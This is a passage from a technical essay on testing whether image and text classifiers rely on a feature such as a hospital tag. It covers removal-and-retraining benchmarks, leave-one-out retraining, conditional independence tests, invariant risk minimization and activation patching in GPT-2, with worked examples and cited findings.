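For photos, Rong and colleagues propose a less visible filling. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, this gives a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filling by its smoothness.

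The new filling made the benchmark more consistent. A good attribution method should do well whether the tester removes the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. With the constant filling, the rankings of eight methods under these two orders were unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.01, where 1 means identical rankings). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61.

It also made retraining less important. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the constant filling. Rong and colleagues therefore leave retraining out of their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

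ROAD is a removal test on the original model with a better filling, so its result can differ between models A and B. For a tester, using the original model matters more than the computation saved by not retraining. But the evidence for ROAD concerns rankings of attribution methods averaged over many images. It does not establish that this filling isolates the effect of one particular tag, and the usual controls for removal tests still apply.

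### A preference for blurry maps

A method can also improve its ROAR score without giving any more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example. An input has two features, both fair coin tosses, and the label equals the first. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second feature, and an attribution method correctly ranks that feature highest. After the tester removes it and retrains, the new model predicts the label from the first feature with 100% accuracy, which counts as a complete failure of the attribution method. Removing the first feature instead would lower the accuracy to 50%, so a rule that always ranked it highest, regardless of the model, would get the best possible score.

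Their argument rests on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If someone alters an attribution map without consulting the model, the new map can't contain more information about the model than the old one. If the ROAR score improves after such a change, the improvement must therefore come from something other than added information about the model.

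Song and colleagues tried two such changes on real attribution maps: a standard blur and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby. In 81 comparisons across three collections of photos, the blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and the filter improved it 74 times. The ROAD score improved 78 times with the blur and 76 times with the filter, so ROAD's better filling did not solve this problem.

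The probable cause is that blurring gathers the highest scores into solid areas. Neighbouring pixels show roughly what was there when the missing pixels are scattered, but a large hole can remove a whole object. The researchers removed a random half of each picture in a collection of bird photos and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle, although neither mask came from a model. Across ordinary attribution methods, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

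This may also partly explain why two methods beat random removal in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting mask smoothness alongside the scores, but they do not recommend abandoning ROAR.

### Removing the copies one by one

Redundancy is easy to see in text. The review "The movie is great. I really liked it." remains clearly positive without the word "great". An attribution method might correctly show that a model relied on "great" and ignored "liked", but a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead.

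Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this using *Recursive ROAR*, which repeats the attribution step after each retraining. They mask the 10% of words with the highest scores, retrain, compute new scores from the retrained model, mask the next 10%, and so on. In the example, "liked" should get a high score once "great" is masked, and then be masked in the next round.

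On the artificial data with 16 features, recursive ROAR matched the results of the ideal order of removal when the features were ranked by the weights of a linear model, while ordinary ROAR did not. The tests also covered two kinds of language model on eight datasets. On a set of long medical records, where much of the information appears more than once, the simple slope method beat random removal only under recursive ROAR.

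But recursion takes the test further from the original model. After the first round, even the choice of what to remove depends on a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues state that their method evaluates a model's architecture, the general design that all the retrained models share, and can't evaluate a specific trained model.

### Evidence left behind for the wrong class

Madsen and colleagues also found that removing more words sometimes raised the retrained model's accuracy. Attribution methods in these benchmarks explain the score for the correct label. The tester therefore masks the word "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label and gets a high score, but leaves it in positive reviews, where it counts against the label. A review that still contains "bad" is then probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this.

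Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) that the same effect explains why ROAR rates so many established methods as worse than random. In a picture of a handwritten 7, the long stroke also looks like a 1, so a method may give it a negative score. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first then leaves the stroke in pictures of a 7 but deletes it from pictures of a 1, where it scores highly. This turns the stroke from weak evidence for a 7 into strong evidence.

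The proposed remedy is to remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, retrain the model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should stay high. The table shows the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining, with pixels ranked by integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Random removal | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
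| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (photos) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients does worse than random in the middle column, where lower is better, but better than random in the last column, where higher is better. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that this hardly separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison exaggerated the differences under ordinary ROAR by mixing methods that give negative scores with methods that don't.

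The results for handwritten digits also show that retraining can reveal little about which pixels a model uses. A new network was right 97% of the time with only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels and 99% with only the highest-ranked tenth, so either set is nearly enough to identify the digit. The shape of the mask may have helped in both cases, since the positions of the remaining pixels can trace the digit even if their values are hidden.

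Cai and colleagues judge their version partly by whether it favours integrated gradients, which they expect on theoretical grounds to be the best method. This is weak support, because integrated gradients can give a score of zero to a feature that matters, as it does for the parabola 4x(1 − x). In their test on a large transformer, the rankings from integrated gradients were no better than random.

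They also propose a version that is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. It freezes the original network and retrains only the last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, so most of the original model stays in the test. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the top tenth of the pixels reached 83.9% accuracy with full retraining and 31.6% when only the last layer was retrained. Much of the accuracy in the table above therefore came from what a new network could learn, not from the original network's processing.

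### Dropping a single feature

The single-feature version is older and simpler than ROAR. It is known as *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO, from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), where "covariate" means an input feature. The tester trains one model with feature j and another without it, and subtracts the first model's average error from the second's:

LOCO = E[ L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ],

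where L is the error on one example and f₋ⱼ is the model trained without the feature. There is no attribution map, so no ranking of pixels can leak the answer.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that, if both models are the best possible, a nonzero difference in error shows that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features don't. A difference of zero shows that the feature carries no such information if the error is cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, but not if it is squared error. For example, two hospitals might have the same average length of stay, with stays varying much more at one than at the other. Knowing the hospital would not improve a forecast of the average, so the squared error would stay the same, even though the hospital carries information about length of stay.

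These are statements about the data. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that LOCO does not hold the fitted model fixed, and *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects that retraining produces an entirely different model. The second paper also recommends leaving out correlated features together. In the X-ray example without the visible sign, this means dropping the tag, contrast and border together, which lowers the best possible accuracy from 80% to 50%.

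*xplainfi* (2026), a software package for such measures, notes that this test requires one extra training run for each feature. Tests that alter the inputs of a fixed model require no extra training. Repeating each run five times to measure chance variation means ten runs for a single feature, five with it and five without. That takes minutes for a regression on a table and perhaps days for a large image classifier. Almost no one has the resources to do it for a large language model trained from scratch.

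LOCO is most useful before a model exists, or when the developers are willing to replace the one they have, because it shows whether they can do without the tag. If a model trained on images with the tag area covered is just as accurate, they can deploy that model and cover the same area in every new image. The tag then never reaches the model, so the model satisfies strict non-use of the tag and nobody needs to test for it.

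The replacement could still be model D, which gets the same information from the contrast. To look for such proxies, the developers can train a classifier to predict the hospital from what remains in the image. In the example, the diagnosis alone predicts the hospital correctly for 80% of patients, so only an accuracy above 80% would show that the images still contain another trace of the hospital.

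## Comparing predictions across data-generating conditions

Swapping, removing and retraining all require altering images. A tester can instead compare the model's outputs between groups of unaltered images that arose under different conditions, such as two hospitals or two periods. This is often the only option when the concern is an attribute, because nobody can edit an attribute cleanly.

For the X-ray models, the procedure is:

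1. Collect images from both hospitals, and record the hospital and the patient's true diagnosis for each.
2. Run the model once on each image.
3. Compare the two hospitals' scores, separately for sick and healthy patients.
4. Check whether chance could explain any difference.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Splitting by diagnosis is right for X-rays but wrong for some other data, because how to split depends on which variables cause which.

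### Interventions and observations

A change in how the data are produced can sometimes serve as the intervention. Suppose the tagged hospital stops printing tags on 1 March, changes nothing else, and keeps the same mix of patients. Comparing February's scores with March's then shows the effect of a real intervention on the tag. The average score of a model that computes s + 0.4t falls from 1.2 to 0.8. For models C and D it stays at 1.2, because the contrast and the border haven't changed.

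Model B's average also stays the same, at 1.0. Half of the sick patients score 1.4 and half score 1.0, both before and after the change. A swap test catches model B by comparing two versions of the same image. Here, the February and March patients are different people, so increases for some patients can cancel out equal decreases for others.

Intervening on the hospital itself would require something like an ambulance service that sends patients to one hospital or the other at random. Disease would then be equally common at both, and any difference in average score beyond chance would come from the hospital. This difference would be 0 for model A and 0.4 for model D.

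Comparing a model's predictions at two hospitals that admit different patients is purely observational. Model A's average scores differ by 0.6 between the hospitals, even though it ignores everything the hospital affects. The tester needs assumptions about how the data arose to learn anything about the model from such data.

### Two causal graphs

A counterfactually invariant model would give the same output if the attribute had been different. Veitch and colleagues worked out which patterns such a model must show in ordinary data. They considered two causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

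In the *anti-causal* graph, the label causes the input. For example, disease changes how the lungs look on an X-ray, and a critic's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review. In the *causal-direction* graph, the input causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful.

In both graphs the attribute affects part of the input, and it may also be associated with the label for reasons unrelated to the input. One reason is *confounding*, where an unrecorded cause affects both the attribute and the label. For example, if book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also quicker to vote a review helpful, cheerful reviews will get more votes. The other is *selection*, where the attribute and the label both influence which cases enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most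 romantic comedies but only excellent horror films get that many, horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings.

| Direction | Source of the association | What an invariant model must show |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | confounding or selection | same distribution of scores for every attribute value, among cases with the same label |
| Input causes label | confounding only | same distribution of scores for every attribute value, over all cases |
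| Input causes label | selection only | same distribution of scores for every attribute value, among cases with the same label |

The last row needs the extra assumption that, once the attribute and the unaffected part of the input are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label.

The second row differs because splitting by label can create an association. Suppose book reviews get helpful votes easily, while clothing reviews get them only if they are well written. Among reviews with many votes, the clothing reviews will then be better written. If cheerfulness also differs between the two product types, a model that scores only writing quality would give cheerful and gloomy reviews in that group different average scores, even though it ignores cheerfulness.

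### Deriving the condition for X-rays

The X-ray data follow the anti-causal graph. The argument for splitting by diagnosis has four steps.

An invariant model's score can depend only on u, the part of the image that the hospital doesn't affect, since otherwise moving the patient to another hospital would change the score. In the running example, u consists of the visible sign, the orientation and the rare flag.

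The two hospitals' images might differ in u because one hospital has more sick patients, and disease affects u. The hospital itself does not affect u. In the anti-causal graph, this difference in disease rates is the only connection between the hospital and u.

Sick patients all have the disease, so a difference between the hospitals in how common it is can't produce a difference in u among them. So u has the same distribution among sick patients at both hospitals and, by the same reasoning, among healthy ones.

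Finally, the score is a function of u, so it must have the same distribution too:

P(f(X) = v | hospital 1, diagnosis y) = P(f(X) = v | hospital 2, diagnosis y)

for every score v and diagnosis y. Statisticians say that the score and the hospital are *conditionally independent* given the diagnosis.

The table applies this to the example models. Each gap is the average score of tagged images minus that of untagged ones.

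| Model | Gap over all patients | Gap within each diagnosis | Largest change if a patient moved hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.60004 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

Within each diagnosis, the patients no longer contribute to the gap, so model A's gap falls to zero. Models C and D keep a gap of 0.4, which correctly shows that the hospital affects their scores but doesn't show which features carry the effect.

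Comparing the overall averages would wrongly fail model A and wrongly pass a model with the score s − 0.6t, which averages 0.2 at both hospitals but subtracts 0.6 from every tagged patient's score.

### How a dependent model can pass

Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a model can meet the condition without being invariant. The first is that invariance must hold for each individual case, while the condition only constrains distributions. With Model B, half the sick patients at each hospital score 1.0 and half score 1.4, so the two distributions are identical, yet every one of those patients would get a different score at the other hospital. As with signed averages in a swap test, splitting the patients by orientation would expose the dependence, but the tester would have to think of doing so.

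Second, the score can be statistically independent of the attribute even when the attribute affects it. This can happen if some values of the attribute are missing from the data. For example, a model might score images from these two hospitals alike but images from a third very differently. It can also happen if the graph omits a common cause of the attribute and the input. Suppose the tagged hospital's higher contrast adds 0.4 to every score, but its sick patients have milder disease, which lowers their scores by 0.4. The two effects cancel, so sick patients at both hospitals have the same average score.

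Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove the stronger result that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute would change the output. Their simplest example has a yes-or-no output and an attribute with two values. In the hospital setting, each sick patient is one of four types: flagged at both hospitals, at neither, only at the first, or only at the second. Suppose the model flags half of the sick patients at each hospital. The data would look the same whether all sick patients belonged to the first two types, so that the hospital never mattered, or to the last two, so that it always did.

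The rates at which the model flags patients can limit how many decisions depend on the hospital, even though independence alone does not. If the model flags only 10% of sick patients at each of two hospitals, at most 10% would be flagged only at the first and at most 10% only at the second. Switching hospitals would therefore change the decision for at most 20% of sick patients.

### When an invariant model fails

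An invariant model can also fail the condition if the hospitals' patients differ in more than their diagnosis. Suppose the visible sign has a value of 1 in advanced disease and 0.5 in early disease. If 80% of sick patients at the tagged hospital and 20% at the other have advanced disease, model A's average predictions for sick patients are 0.9 and 0.6, a gap of 0.3, even though it ignores the hospital. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs exclude such differences and name this as their main limitation.

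Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. The tester should compare patients who match on enough variables to account for every non-causal association between the hospital and the score, but not on anything that lies on the path from hospital to score or results from it. Here that means matching on severity as well as diagnosis. Matching on contrast would break the rule, because the hospital determines the contrast, and model D depends on the hospital through the contrast.

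Errors in the recorded diagnosis have a similar effect. Suppose a random 10% of diagnoses are wrong. Of the patients recorded as sick, 97% really are sick at the tagged hospital, where most patients are sick, but only 69% are at the other hospital, where most patients are healthy. Model A's scores would therefore show a gap of 0.28 among patients recorded as sick.

### Experiments with text classifiers

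To test whether the condition is useful in practice, Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for violating it, using versions of BERT, a widely used language model. The penalty measured the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two values of the attribute, either within each label or over all cases.

In the first experiment, the model classified Amazon reviews of clothes and shoes as positive or negative. The researchers attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and selected 13,315 training reviews so that the suffix predicted the rating 70% of the time. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them and measure exactly how often the prediction changed. This is an anti-causal problem, so the right penalty is the one applied within each label. That penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed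 to 1.4%. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to work well greatly reduced accuracy.

They then used real associations between a review's sentiment and two different labels, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Predicting helpful votes from the text is a causal-direction problem, and predicting whether the product is in the "Clothing" category is anti-causal. In both cases, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anti-causal case, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

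The classifiers trained without a penalty also lost accuracy quickly when the association between sentiment and label changed. For helpful votes, where sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training cases, accuracy fell below chance when they agreed in 80% of the test cases. Classifiers with the matching penalty lost less accuracy under such changes but were slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

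On a third dataset, of sentence pairs, the classifier gave the same answer to every input when the penalty was too strong. Such a model passes the test trivially because it ignores the whole input, so testers should report accuracy alongside any evidence that a model ignores a feature.

These results are good evidence that pushing a model towards the right condition reduces its dependence on the attribute. They are weaker evidence that a model that meets the condition has no dependence left, since it took swaps to find the remaining 1.4%.

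### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Both conditions are well known in fairness research. When the attribute is a protected one such as race or sex, *demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, and *equalized odds* requires this within each true label. Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is the same as counterfactual fairness, so a counterfactually fair model must satisfy demographic parity under some causal structures and equalized odds under others.

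With respect to hospital, model A satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it flags 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at the other.

Auditors often check equalized odds on decisions instead of scores by comparing error rates between groups. As in a swap test, the result then depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, all five example models pass with no errors at either hospital, but at 0.3, models C and D wrongly flag every healthy patient at the tagged hospital and none at the other.

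Fawkes and Evans also show how demanding counterfactual fairness is. When all the variables are discrete, the only invariant predictors in almost every causal model are those that use nothing the attribute affects. If race affects everything recorded about a person, as some researchers argue, only a predictor that gives everyone the same output is counterfactually fair.

### The limits of conditional independence tests

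With only two diagnoses, step 4 is easy. The tester shuffles the hospital labels among the sick patients many times, recomputes the gap each time, and checks whether the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps. The tester then does the same for the healthy patients. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that when the variable to match on is discrete, there are tests that keep false alarms below a chosen rate at any sample size and detect every dependence given enough data.

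Matching on a continuous variable, such as a precise measure of severity, is much harder because no two patients have exactly the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can work in this case without further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also raises the alarm at most 5% of the time when conditional independence fails, no matter how strong the dependence or how large the sample. Passing such a test would therefore be no evidence of conditional independence, since dependent models would also pass at least 95% of the time.

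In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) give an example of this problem in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The third quantity's exact value explains the whole relationship between the other two, but if we measure it less precisely, they still seem related after we account for it. A test that never mistakes such cases for real dependence can't detect real dependence either.

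Practical tests therefore assume that the distributions change smoothly, so that patients of similar severity are comparable. Shah and Peters propose predicting the score from severity, predicting the hospital from severity, and checking whether the two predictions' errors are correlated. The test's validity depends mainly on how good the predictions are. But it averages over all severities, so it can miss a model whose score goes up with the tag in mild cases and down in severe ones. He et al. constructed a dependence whose sign alternates in this way, which the test cannot detect.

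More flexible tests can detect it, but they raise more false alarms. In two simulations by He and colleagues, one such test wrongly reported dependence 21% and 10% of the time, when the usual target is 5%. Making the test more sensitive increased false alarms further when there was little data for the predictions, because the test then picked up prediction errors.

Sutherland asked whether it would help to weaken the guarantee, so that the false-alarm rate need only settle at 5% eventually, for each distribution separately. This helps only partly, because any such test still detects some dependent distributions barely more than 5% of the time, even with unlimited data. But there is also a test that is eventually almost certain to detect any dependence above a threshold the tester chooses. That test suits claims that a model nearly ignores a feature, although the amount of data it needs depends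 on the unknown distribution.

### Stable accuracy across environments

Developers often cite a model's equal accuracy across several *environments* (datasets collected under different conditions) as evidence that it ignores a feature. This is weak evidence unless the association between the feature and the label varies across those environments.

In the example data, a classifier that diagnoses patients from the tag alone is right 80% of the time. It would be equally accurate in fifty other regions if one hospital in each used the tag and the patients divided in the same way. In a region where the tagged hospital treated the healthier patients instead, with the percentages reversed, the classifier would be right 20% of the time.

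Researchers often study this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green so that the colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three environments. The colour indicates the right label in two of them, with strengths of 90% and 80%, and the wrong label in the third, with a strength of 90%. Standard methods were accurate in the first two environments and poor in the third. Adding a fourth environment in which the colour indicated the right label, at 70%, left a large gap in accuracy between the worst environment and the typical one, while adding one in which it indicated the wrong label, at 80%, nearly closed the gap.

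Accuracy can also stay the same when the association reverses, even though the model uses the feature. Models B to E, for example, make no errors at a cut-off of 0.5, whatever the mix of patients.

A change in accuracy also does not prove that the model uses the feature, because a model that ignores the tag will still make more mistakes at a site with harder cases or blurrier images.

A recent evaluation of Google's mammography system shows how hard such results can be to interpret. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The system detected more cancers than the first human reader (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), with no systematic differences between demographic groups. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12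 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that its cut-offs needed adjusting because the data had shifted. A shift like this could come from scanners, as in model D, or from different patients, as in model A. Comparing scores among women with the same diagnosis would help to distinguish the two causes.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and co-workers proposed in 2019, uses several environments during training to look for a summary of the input for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. The idea is that if the summary includes colour, and colour's association with the label varies between environments, the best predictor will vary too. A developer might therefore claim that a model trained this way ignores colour.

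*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be wrong even in a tiny version of Colored MNIST. The label is +1 or −1, and the input consists of a digit and a colour. The digit indicates the correct label 90% of the time. The colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The table gives each method's output when the digit indicates +1, and its average loss (half the squared error).

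| Training method | Output, colour agrees with digit | Output, colour disagrees | Loss in the two training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, as defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Its simplified form | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The method as defined ignores colour, but it is too hard to compute for most real models. The practical algorithm is based on a simplified form, which depends on colour even more than ordinary training does. Changing the colour moves the output by 0.66 with the simplified form and by 0.49 with ordinary training. Comparing accuracy would not reveal these differences, because the sign of the output always follows the digit, so all three models are right 90% of the time in all three environments.

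The simplified form goes wrong because it requires only that multiplying all the outputs by a constant would not improve them in any training environment. A model that ignores colour meets this requirement, but so do some models that use colour. Kamath and colleagues prove that adding any number of environments in which the colour is right more than 72% of the time does not change the result. When they trained neural networks on images in this setting, the practical algorithm did about as badly as ordinary training, but no worse. It did much better on the original Colored MNIST problem.

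*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) treats environments as interventions that change how some features are associated with the label. If everything is linear, invariant risk minimization reliably finds a model that ignores those features only if the environments outnumber them. An image may have thousands of such features, while a developer may have data from only a dozen hospitals. With too few environments, some model that uses the features also satisfies the method's requirement exactly and predicts better in training, so the method selects it.

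Without linearity, a model can pass this test almost perfectly and still use the changing features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores these features on nearly all the training data but uses them on inputs unlike any in training. With 1,000 such features and one reasonable choice of constants, the model uses them on about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs by their formula, too few for any realistic sample to contain one. Yet in a sufficiently different environment where the features' associations with the label reverse, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

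Benchmark results give little reason to trust the training method over a direct test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for new environments on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that in a later benchmark of ten real-world datasets, even methods that excelled on artificial shifts lost much of their accuracy under natural shifts.

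*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also reports only a small benefit from invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, a network that received grey images was 82% accurate in a new environment, compared with 72% for invariant risk minimization and 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93%, 91% and 90%. The remaining 2-point gap between invariant risk minimization and the grey-image network could come from using colour or from something else about the training. Recolouring the test images and rerunning the model trained with invariant risk minimization would show whether it uses colour.

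### What the comparison costs

The test takes little computation, with one model run per image and no edits or retraining. Labeling usually takes the most work, since the tester needs the attribute and the true diagnosis for every image. The mammography study followed women for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed.

The comparison also needs more images than a swap test, because it compares different patients. Of the 1,000 images in the running example, 400 show sick patients at the tagged hospital and only 100 show sick patients at the untagged one. If scores among patients with the same diagnosis have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the two groups' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so the comparison could easily miss a true gap much below 0.07. With 10,000 images, that threshold falls to about 0.02, which is still far too high to detect model E's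 dependence, since it appears on only 1 image in 20,000.

Small groups can also mislead testers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that corrected models did substantially worse on test data than expected from their per-group accuracy on validation data. The smallest groups had very few validation images, and a model can classify so few correctly by luck, especially if the developers try many versions and keep the best.

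Varied environments are harder to get than more data. A developer can pay for more images from the same hospitals, but it may be impossible to find a hospital where the tag is associated with health instead of disease. Drawing a causal graph takes no computation, but data alone often can't show which graph is correct. Confounding and selection can produce the same association between helpful votes and cheerful reviews, and they require different comparisons. To choose between them, the tester has to find out how the people who assembled the dataset decided what to include.

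## Measuring how much of the feature's effect passes through internal units

A tester who can read and overwrite a network's intermediate values can also investigate how the tag affects the score. These values belong to *internal units*, which may be single neurons, whole layers, or *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information from one word's position to another's. Swapping the tag changes the values of some units, and those changes may then alter the score.

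### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from research on medical treatments. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin and how much is direct. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the direct part in 1992 and called it "pure". Pearl renamed it "natural".

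In an X-ray model, the tag t takes the place of the drug and an internal unit m takes the place of the aspirin. Let m(t) be the unit's value when the tag is t. Let Y(t, m(t′)) be the score of an image with tag t when the tester holds the unit at the value it would have had with tag t′. The rest of the image stays the same. Adding the tag then has three effects:

- *total effect* = Y(1, m(1)) − Y(0, m(0))
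- *natural direct effect* = Y(1, m(0)) − Y(0, m(0))
- *natural indirect effect* = Y(0, m(1)) − Y(0, m(0))

For the direct effect, the image has the tag but the unit keeps its untagged value. For the indirect effect, the image has no tag but the unit takes its tagged value.

Model B, for example, has the score s + 0.4 (t XOR g). Suppose the network computes one unit, m = tg, and then the equivalent score s + 0.4(t + g − 2m).

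| Orientation g | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in each row because this score is linear in t and m. Pearl shows that they need not do so otherwise. What always holds is

total effect = natural direct effect + [Y(1, m(1)) − Y(1, m(0))],

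where the bracket measures the unit's contribution on the tagged image instead of the untagged one. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) also gives the mirror image of this formula, which measures the direct part on the tagged side and the indirect part on the untagged side.

The difference matters when the feature and the unit have an effect only in combination. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin. The same problem arises in a network with a unit m = t and the score s + 0.4tm. Adding the tag raises the score by 0.4, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero. A tester who measured only these two effects would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the tag.

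Pearl also discusses hiring, where courts ask whether an applicant's sex directly affects the decision, and an effect through qualifications may be acceptable. This distinction doesn't apply to internal units, because a neuron is part of the model, while qualifications are facts about the applicant. If the tag affects the output through a neuron, the model is using the tag just as much as if the effect were direct.

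### Patching

Researchers can rarely measure a natural direct effect for one patient, because they would have to observe the same person both with and without the treatment. A network has no such problem, since the tester can run it on the same image as often as necessary. The usual technique is *patching*, which copies a unit's value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general procedure, which for the tag becomes:

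1. Run the model on a tagged image and on a copy without the tag. Save both scores and the unit's value in each run.
2. Run the untagged copy again, but overwrite the unit with its tagged value and let the later layers compute as usual. The change from the untagged score is the natural indirect effect.
3. Run the tagged image again with the unit's untagged value. The difference from the untagged score is the natural direct effect.
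4. Repeat for the other units.

Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying values between them can locate the units that handle the landmark, but not those that detect that the text is in English. The two X-rays must therefore differ only in the tag, as in a swap test.

### Gender in GPT-2

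Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave five sizes of GPT-2 sentence openings such as "The nurse said that", then divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it.

In the worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the change in the ratio divided by the original ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Over 2,873 sentences made from 17 templates and 169 professions, the total effect averaged 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest version. It averaged only 0.12 for a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so nearly all of the effect came from training.

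To find which neurons carried the effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave neurons at that word's position the values they would have had for "man". In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding layer and the layer after it.

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". They then compared the continuations "was caring", which suggests the nurse, and "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so it did not pass through those ten alone.

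The neurons' effects were far from additive. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Measuring effects with a ratio probably exaggerates this amplification. If ten units each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 would sum to 6, but their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. However, they report that their results also held under other measures, including ones based on differences in probability.

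Bias also accounts for only part of the total effect. A model should predict "he" after "The man said that", and the edit removes the profession as well as adding a gender. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how gender information reaches the prediction than of how much the model relies on stereotypes.

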